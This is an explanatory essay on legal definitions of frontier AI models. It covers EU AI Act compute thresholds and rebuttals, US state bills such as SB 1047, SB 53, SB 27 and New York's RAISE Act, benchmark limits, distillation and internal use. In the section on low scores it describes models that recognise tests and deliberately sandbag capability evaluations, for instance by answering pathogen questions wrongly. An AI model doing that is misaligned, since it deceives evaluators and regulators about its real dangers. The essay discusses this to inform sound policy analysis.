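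Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the affected party can disprove it. Under Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the total before the main training run begins. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method. If the estimate were 9 × 10^24, the company would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it would have to keep counting operations through post-training and any later development.

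With its notification, the company may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should provide benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission accepts a challenge to the presumption of systemic risk only if the arguments "manifestly" call it into question, and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and let it respond. The company's duties continue in the meantime.

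A rebuttal is difficult because the company knows its planned compute before training, so the two weeks may pass before there is any model to test. The guidelines therefore accept forecasts, such as those based on how performance has grown with scale in earlier models. If the Commission accepted a forecast that the model would trail the leaders by a year, but the finished model equalled them, the company would have to notify again and the Commission could reverse its decision.

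Safeguards don't help a company's rebuttal. In the Commission's view, a model that would answer questions about pathogens if its filter were removed still poses the risk, and the filter is one of the measures the company must take to reduce it.

A model trained with only 8 × 10^24 operations still belongs to the class if it matches the most advanced models, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption. However, until the Commission adopts further criteria, the guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for notification, except for certain modified models. The developer could therefore have the other duties of the class without having to notify anyone. The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires notification from any provider whose model has high-impact capabilities, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could still find that the developer should have notified.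 The developer could fairly reply that it had no official capability test to apply.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. It asks whether the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, reproduced in Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or related quantities such as cost and energy), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The others include benchmark results and the numbers of business and other registered users. Because impact counts, the Commission might designate a model much less capable than the leading ones if a large part of the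 European economy relied on it.

| How a model enters the class | When the duties begin | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | When the model meets the threshold | Arguments sent with the notification |
| High-impact capabilities with less compute | When the model has those capabilities | Arguments sent with a notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the developer | Request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
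| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition, with a possible fine | No reassessment procedure in Article 52 |

Under Article 52, developers can request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models under Annex XIII. A model that entered the class by exceeding 10^25 operations has no express way to leave it once newer models surpass it. This keeps older models that are still dangerous in the class, whereas a pure ranking could drop them. But it fits poorly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models, and the developer of an old chatbot might ask a court to decide which prevails.

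### Classification since August 2025

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. During the first year, developers of models with systemic risk were legally required to notify the Commission, which also expected them to cooperate informally with its technical staff.

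The panel of 60 scientists first met shortly before enforcement began, so its alerts can hardly have led to a designation before then. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions neither designations nor successful rebuttals. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a first test of the Commission's new powers.

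The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, did not change this procedure. The Commission's online edition of the act marks every passage the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 52 or in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission also did not use the procedure when it designated ChatGPT in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that this decision came under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The decision concerns the chatbot as a service and does not classify the models behind it.

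Rebuttals will probably become more important as more models pass 10^25 operations. The standard in Article 3(64) rises with the best models, so a growing share of the models above the threshold will be far behind the best ones, and their developers will have good arguments for leaving the class. The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act. If it doesn't, its staff could spend much of their time studying models that nobody considers dangerous.

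### Defining the frontier by what regulators do not know

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses a definition based on how well officials understand a model. This "epistemic element" would distinguish well-understood models, which pose only known risks, from poorly understood ones, whose risks may be unfamiliar. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US statute under which the Environmental Protection Agency lists the chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Some listed chemicals are dangerous, but regulators are familiar with them. Any chemical that isn't on the list is "new", and nobody may manufacture it without a license.

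An AI law could similarly treat a model as "frontier" until a regulator had studied it and added it to a list. Like the original 10^26 threshold, this would single out the models that officials knew least about. Such an epistemic definition would also give developers a reason to help officials understand a model, since that is how the model would leave the class, whereas under a capability threshold developers benefit from low test scores.

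The main weakness of the comparison with chemicals is that models change. Benzene has the same structure in every factory, so anyone can check whether it is on the list, but a developer may retrain a model every month or connect it to new tools. If the regulator treated every changed version as a new model, it could never finish the list, but if it treated them all as the same model, a developer could get a harmless version listed and then train it in virology. The paper acknowledges that the definition might be hard to apply, and suggests either using a proxy for unknown capabilities or setting a procedure for a regulator to classify models.

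A model can also be familiar without being safe. Under an epistemic definition, a model would stop being "frontier" once officials knew that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, so the law would need other rules for models with known dangers. Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to exempt models weaker than one already shown to be safe is better in this respect, because officials' familiarity with a model would not be enough to exempt it. But unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, an epistemic definition would cover risks that nobody has thought to test for.

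### Why a low score proves little

All of these definitions eventually rely on tests, and most tests require a finished model. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, is available a little earlier. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength. Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on this measure, and laboratories would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. But pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a law that relied on it alone could miss the skills that most concerned lawmakers.

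Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, test finished models more directly, but they become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes this problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results. If a regulator used MMLU to apply Article 3(64), a cheap model that scored 90% would "match" the most advanced models, even though they might be far better at tasks the test no longer measures.

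Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, give the model tools or let it make more attempts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for benchmarks that include software engineering and cybersecurity. It treats the low-elicitation forecasts as conservative, because nobody has optimized the agent or given it extra computation for its answers. A company that wants to rebut the EU's presumption has a reason to submit low-elicitation results, but a reason to publish high-elicitation results when it advertises the model. The Commission could therefore start by comparing the scores in the notification with those in the launch announcement.

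A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which was one reason to treat the results of Anthropic's audit as preliminary. On capability tests, it may deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model trained to avoid helping with weapons might learn to give wrong answers about pathogens instead of refusing. Testers might then record that it lacks the knowledge, and the developer could submit an incorrect rebuttal in good faith.

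Poor elicitation and sandbagging both make scores too low, so a high score is usually better evidence than a low one. A high score can mislead if the model has memorized the answers, but testers can check for that with new questions. A model that breaks into a well-protected test server has shown that it can, while one that fails might succeed next week for another team with better tools. Capability tests are therefore more reliable for bringing a model into a regulated class than for removing it, and the EU needs them for both. This asymmetry is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers in a rebuttal, even if some harmless models remain in the class.

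### Combining benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues designed their statistical method partly to deal with benchmarks wearing out, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to continuously updated data. The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α_b of 3, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 would score about 18%, 50% and 82%. Models with capabilities of 4 and 5 would both score over 99%, so telling them apart would require a harder benchmark.

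Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

A regulator could use such an index to apply Article 3(64), but it would have to decide how close counts as a match. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was only four or five months behind the best. Measurement error makes the decision harder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses the public index with its different scale, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the threshold at 155, the score would fall below it but much of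 the range would be above it. The law should therefore specify that the central estimate counts. Otherwise, developers and regulators will each choose the end of the range that suits them.

The larger weakness is that the index reduces ability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A model could have a middling index score and still be one of the best at writing malicious software. The index is better suited to the EU's approach, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, than to the American order's, which focuses on dangerous tasks. The Center for Data Innovation cites Article 3(64) as a precedent for a definition that changes as the technology advances, but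 wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to base an American definition on capabilities relevant to the risks. That would require separate tests for biology, hacking and evasion of control.

An independent party must also calculate the index. Anthropic has its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on an Anthropic model, scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones. If a company supported a rebuttal with a private index, the Commission could not check the company's position relative to competitors that had not taken the same tests.

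### Expert panels and outside evaluators

Experts can weigh evidence that no index includes, such as a red-team report (an account of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or a sudden improvement in one field. Unlike the panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, the EU's scientists can also alert the Commission to a model without waiting for a developer's declaration. But developers cannot predict a panel's judgment as easily as they can add up operations. This is partly why it makes sense for duties under an Annex XIII designation to begin only when the Commission informs the developer.

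A panel still needs good test results, and the European Commission now has strong powers to obtain them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

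These powers address some of the testing problems. Evaluators who have the weights can remove safeguards and train the model further to try to draw out hidden skills. They can also demand access to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs, which might reveal knowledge that its answers don't show. Neither method is certain to expose sandbagging, but both are better than questioning the model through the public website.

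In the United States, outside testing depends much more on companies' consent. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for such access. California requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and New York removed a stricter requirement before its law was signed. Illinois does require outside evaluation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced that it planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such access could be as useful as the Commission's, but a company that grants it voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

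The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, including providers not under evaluation. It only has to consider these ties, so it could still appoint someone who had recently tested a competitor's model. The developer could object, and the Commission would have to choose between an expert with a possible conflict of interest and one with less experience of bringing out a model's full capabilities.

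## Developer size, training cost and derived models

Capability is hard to measure, so American drafters have mostly kept training compute as their main test and added a financial test that a company can check against its accounts. This second test may concern what a model cost to train, or how much its developer earns or spends on research. Its effect depends heavily on whether both tests must be met or only one.

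### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

A definition that joins two tests with "or" covers any model that meets either one, so a developer can avoid the law only by staying below both thresholds. It also covers any model that one of the tests wrongly includes. If the tests are joined with "and", a developer can avoid the law by staying below one threshold, and the definition leaves out any model that either test wrongly excludes.

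The May 2024 version of California's vetoed SB 1047, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.

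Suppose chips have become cheap, and a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million. At the same price per operation, another company trains an efficient model with 5 × 10^25 operations for $15 million. Because of better algorithms, this model performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Definition | Large model | Efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 (bill) | Covered | Covered |
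| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Not covered | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Covered | Not covered |
| AB 1 (bill, December 2026) | Covered | Covered |

The May text covers the large model because of its compute and the efficient model because of its performance. The final text covers neither, because the large model fails the cost test and the efficient model fails both the compute and cost tests. SB 53 covers only the large model, since it has no cost test to exclude that model and no performance test to include the efficient one. AB 1 would cover both because its compute threshold is 10^25 operations.

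The cost floor in the final text would have worked like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. At the prices in the example, $100 million buys about 3.3 × 10^26 operations, so that would have been the effective threshold. The bill calculated cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a generous discount could not have used its lower actual cost. If the large model's $60 million was a discounted price for compute that cost $110 million at average market prices, the final text would have covered the model.

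A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, perhaps to 4 × 10^25 to cover the efficient model. The law still would not have covered that model, because training it would have cost far less than $100 million and the agency could not change that minimum.

The performance test in the May version had two other problems. No model released in 2024 had passed 10^26 operations, so developers would have had to extrapolate the standard from smaller models. The standard would also have stayed fixed as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year, a model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations would have met the standard by 2026. At the prices in the example, such a model costs less than $1 million to train, so the "or" would have covered many companies not generally considered frontier developers.

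Governor Newsom raised concerns about which models the bill covered when he vetoed it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). SB 53, which followed a year later, replaced the minimum training cost with a test of the developer's size.

### Revenue as the test of a developer

SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements.

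Committee amendments to SB 53 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis, and the threshold had risen to $500 million by the time the bill was enacted. New York adopted the $500 million test in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's approach. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, uses the same figure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

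Revenue is easy to audit, and a company knows at the start of each year whether it is above the threshold. But using the previous year's revenue delays the classification of fast-growing developers. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029, and it might have released several frontier models by then.

The revenue test also leaves out a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Suppose a laboratory raises $6 billion, spends $2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but has no product. The training run makes it a frontier developer, but it is not a large one because investors' money is not revenue. If a technology company with billions in revenue controlled the laboratory, the affiliate rule would make it large. If the company held only a 30% stake, the outcome would depend on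 whether it had control, which the act does not define.

New York's original law would have covered this laboratory. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. New York later replaced this definition with California's revenue test, under which the heaviest duties do not apply to the laboratory.

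A foreign developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might also fall below the revenue threshold. A foreign start-up with $200 million in sales would not count as large, but a subsidiary of a big foreign group would, because the test isn't limited to American sales. California officials may have no way to check a private foreign company's accounts.

The developer could also dispute whether the law applies to it. The law firm Cooley points out in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and that California courts generally presume state law does not apply outside the state. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If a bank in Manhattan downloaded the foreign model and ran it on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York.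 Its developer could then have duties there without having any customers in the state, though collecting a fine from it would be much harder.

Government bodies mostly fall outside these definitions. New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to a "person", a term whose definition ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". SB 1047 used the same wording. A laboratory run directly by a government ministry therefore can't be a frontier developer in New York. It is less clear whether a state-owned company can be one, because the definition lists companies and corporations, but the word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. SB 53 does not define "person", and courts often hesitate to apply such a general word to a government.

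Revenue can be a poor measure of a developer's role in AI, as the example of universities shows. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. Cooley notes that California has no such exemption. A private Californian university with a teaching hospital could easily have more than $500 million in revenue. If it trained one model above the compute threshold, it would be a large frontier developer, while the laboratory with $6 billion from investors would not.

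### Research spending in SB 27

A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. California's SB 27, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is backing (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), would apply its limits on AI research to a "very large frontier developer". A company would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, over the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Dean Ball's draft federal law also sets the threshold at $1 billion, but counts spending over 36 months, so it would cover a company that spent $350 million a year.

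SB 27 would probably not cover the foreign start-up either, unless its research budget was much larger than its sales. Nor would the bill cover a profitable company that trained one big model for $200 million and did little other AI research, however high its revenue. That fits the bill's purpose of slowing the automation of AI research, since such a company does very little of that research.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry that companies could easily avoid the spending test. They read the bill as counting only research on models above 10^25 operations. If a company spent $800 million on one model of 3 × 10^25 operations and $2 billion on experiments with models just below 10^25, it could report $800 million and stay outside the bill. Lifland and colleagues also point out that start-ups could do AI research with a covered company's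 models without that research counting toward the company's limits, and the company might then obtain the results.

Companies would find it harder to stay below a revenue threshold on purpose, because few would give up sales to escape a reporting duty. A spending test comes closer to measuring what a developer can build, but it requires auditors to decide which engineers and chips contributed to frontier models.

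### Whether to exempt small firms

The main argument for exempting small firms is that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a safety framework, the assessments behind it and the staff to maintain both cost $3 million a year. That would be 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $30 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $30 billion. A law that applied equally to both could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. An exemption also lets a small agency concentrate on the few developers whose models reach the most people.

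SB 53's revenue test exempts small companies even if they are at the frontier. The bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA, refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a good reason to exempt a company that is both small and behind, but the findings include no reason for treating a small company at the frontier more lightly.

The argument against the exemption is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, that virus is just as deadly whether the developer earned $5 million or $5 billion. A small developer may also have fewer people to test the model and secure its weights. Revenue is a particularly misleading measure for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it even as it spreads more widely than most commercial models. The developer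 can't recall downloaded copies if someone later discovers a dangerous capability.

These arguments concern different duties. Reporting an incident costs little, and SB 53 sensibly requires it from frontier developers of any size. For the heavier duties, a legislature could count a developer as large if it had either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in spending on compute for frontier models, the threshold in New York's original law. This would cover a laboratory that had spent that much but had no product, and exempt a start-up that had trained one model for $60 million. A company that can pay $100 million for compute can presumably also afford a safety framework.

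### Fine-tuned models and the missing developer

Many companies build new models by fine-tuning existing ones, or training them further on additional data. The final version of SB 1047 treated a company as the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill generally treated a model with smaller changes as a "covered model derivative", and it required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

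The wording of the derivative rule had a large gap. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $2,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the person who fine-tuned it also combined it with other software. The "and" was probably a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the bill required developers to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

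SB 53 and New York's amended act have no category of derivatives. They add the compute from fine-tuning to that of the original training run, which works well if one company does both. But if company A publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and company B improves it with another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has done that. On this reading, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a transparency report about it.

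The state could answer that the rule for counting compute includes the original run, so A's operations count toward B's total when B builds on A's model. That would close the gap, but it would also turn anyone who spent $500 fine-tuning a published model already above 10^26 operations into a frontier developer. Legislators who wanted to spare small companies are unlikely to have intended this. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to assess whether doing so brings them within the law, though few of them would be covered on the more literal reading.

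CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers, so the companies that supply the computers have no duties under either. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

### Distillation and New York's 2026 amendments

Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability without a large training run. The developer has a strong "teacher" model produce answers, then trains a smaller "student" model on them. By the usual formula, training a student with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is just over 1% of the threshold in SB 53, and it does not depend on how strong the teacher is.

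SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and its rule for counting compute probably doesn't include the teacher's training. A student starts with new parameters, so its developer isn't modifying "a preceding foundation model". Pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters, and quantization, which stores them less precisely, both start from the original parameters. A pruned version of a frontier model would therefore keep the original's compute total and remain a frontier model, while the count for a distilled model of the same size and ability would start at zero.

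New York's legislature tried to prevent this in 2025 by defining "frontier model" to include a model distilled from one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

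This clause covered fewer models than it seemed to. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the student in the example would have cost too little to qualify. The teacher also had to meet the compute and cost tests, so a student's own student was not covered. A developer might have fallen outside the word "supervised" by using the teacher to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning rather than to supply answers for it to copy.

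The act's duties also applied only to large developers, which had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. It would have needed to make 17 such models to pass $100 million. The clause therefore mostly affected the smaller models that leading companies distill from their own best ones, and did little about outsiders who distilled those companies' models.

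Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

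The amendments removed the $100 million cost floor, so the cheap large model in the earlier example is now a frontier model in New York. They also removed the distillation clause, so a distilled model below 10^26 operations is not. A court would probably treat that deletion as deliberate, and the state would then struggle to argue that the phrase "other material modifications" covers distilled models.

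The legislature had reasonable grounds for deleting the clause, but it could have kept the rule for models that leading companies distill from their own. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost any new model learns partly from the output of larger ones, and the clause did not specify how much of this would bring a model under the rule. A regulator would also have had trouble proving which teacher model a company had used if the company denied it. That problem mainly concerns outsiders, since a leading company knows which of its own models it has distilled.

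New York also dropped its ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It added a requirement that large frontier developers file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The regulator will publish a list of those that have filed, which makes the developer test easier to apply because anyone will be able to see which companies consider themselves covered.

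### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Under SB 53, such a model is still a frontier model, because the definition depends on training, not release. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use. The developer must also send the state summaries of those risks, normally every three months, which are exempt from California's public records law. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents that involve internal models.

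A developer has to publish a public transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A laboratory with no revenue and no product would therefore not have to publish one. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but the state might otherwise never learn what the model could do.

New York's 2025 text was much stricter because it defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use. It made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model" and for evaluating that model "or other frontier models", but the training exception did not mention other models. A company that used one frontier model to write the code for its successor would therefore arguably have deployed the first model, and would have needed a safety protocol before doing so. The 2026 amendments adopted California's narrower meaning, so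 internal use no longer counts as deployment.

SB 27 would regulate this kind of internal use directly. For a set period after a frontier model's parameters last changed, a very large developer could serve the model to customers but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill does not yet specify how long this period would be. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could keep using smaller models for this research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues think training methods may already be improving fast enough for a new model below that threshold to outperform the older, larger models a company could use after a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

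## Keeping a definition up to date

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers. Its regulations defined them by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, commercially available computers soon became fast enough to make the first threshold obsolete. The Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. Eventually MTOPS itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

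Changing the number could solve only the first of these problems. One machine's theoretical speed, for example, is a poor guide to the computing power of a buyer who links a thousand ordinary computers together. A threshold based on training compute could have both problems. If better algorithms let developers build leading models with 5 × 10^25 operations, a legislature can lower the threshold. If a model's abilities come to depend mostly on distillation or on computation after training, no training compute threshold will identify the dangerous models, and the law will need a different test.

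The politics of revising the two thresholds also differ. The supercomputer threshold had become too broad, so the industry wanted it raised. The 10^26 threshold now misses some of the best AI models, but companies that a lower threshold would newly cover have a reason to oppose the change.

### Statutes, rules, delegated acts and outside standards

A new statute can change any part of a definition, including the measure it uses, but legislating is usually slow. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect about 15 months later. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly tenfold in that time.

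Federal agencies can change their own definitions without a new statute, but they generally have to follow a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. Van Arsdale and Frazier collected estimates of how long the process takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration put its own average at three and a half years, and the Department of Transportation put its at one and a half. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. Minor changes to a definition may take less time.

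At that rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold during a rulemaking of a year and a half, and about 530-fold during one of three and a half years. An agency that proposed a threshold of 10^26 to cover that capability would have to lower it to about 7 × 10^24 by the end of the shorter rulemaking, or about 2 × 10^23 by the end of the longer one.

An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Another agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on the volume of farm products, because it couldn't reasonably predict markets and weather a month ahead. A regulator might make the same argument after an unexpected breakthrough in training methods. The argument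 would be weaker for gradual improvement, which the regulator could have foreseen. Congress can avoid a dispute over good cause by setting a deadline for updates or by letting a rule take effect before the public comments on it.

The European Commission has a simpler procedure for its 10^25 threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs it to amend the threshold through a delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it could add a capability test, but the word "supplement" suggests that it could not abolish the compute test.

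A definition can also refer to a standard that an outside organization maintains. A federal regulation can incorporate only a specified version of such a standard, so adopting a new version requires another rule. Congress has more freedom. The federal food and drug statute defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. Another statute requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate revisions of private toy safety standards into its rules.

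Congress could define a frontier model by its score on an outside capability index. The definition would then change without a new vote, but the index's publisher would effectively decide which companies had legal duties. Relying on an outside standard is safer for a narrower technical matter, such as how to count training operations.

| Method | Who decides | Time needed | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
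| New statute | Legislature, usually with the executive's signature | Often more than a year | Anything |
| Federal agency rule | Agency, after public comment | Six months to over four years | Whatever the statute lets the agency define |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then normally three to six months | The threshold, benchmarks and indicators |
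| Outside standard | Standards organization | Depends on the organization | Whatever the law ties to the standard |

### Small electric motors and the end of Chevron deference

Courts also limit American agencies. A federal energy statute lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of that term does not settle every case. In 2010 the department issued a regulatory definition that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small.

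The court applied Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. It first asked whether the statute was ambiguous, and found that it was. It then asked whether the department's reading was reasonable. Because it was, the court had to accept that reading, even if the judges might have preferred another. The department won in 2011.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference. A court hearing the motor case today would compare the two sides' definitions and choose the one that better fit the statute. It would consider the department's expertise but follow the department only if its reasoning was persuasive. The department could still argue that the power to set standards for small motors implies a power to define them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this argument would probably be less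 likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011.

Suppose a federal statute requires testing of "frontier models" without saying who may define them, and the Commerce Department sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. A company with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 sues, arguing that its model isn't "frontier" because it is a year behind the best ones. Before 2024, the company would have had to show that the department's threshold was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade the judges that its own reading of "frontier" is better, and the word's ordinary meaning would help its case.

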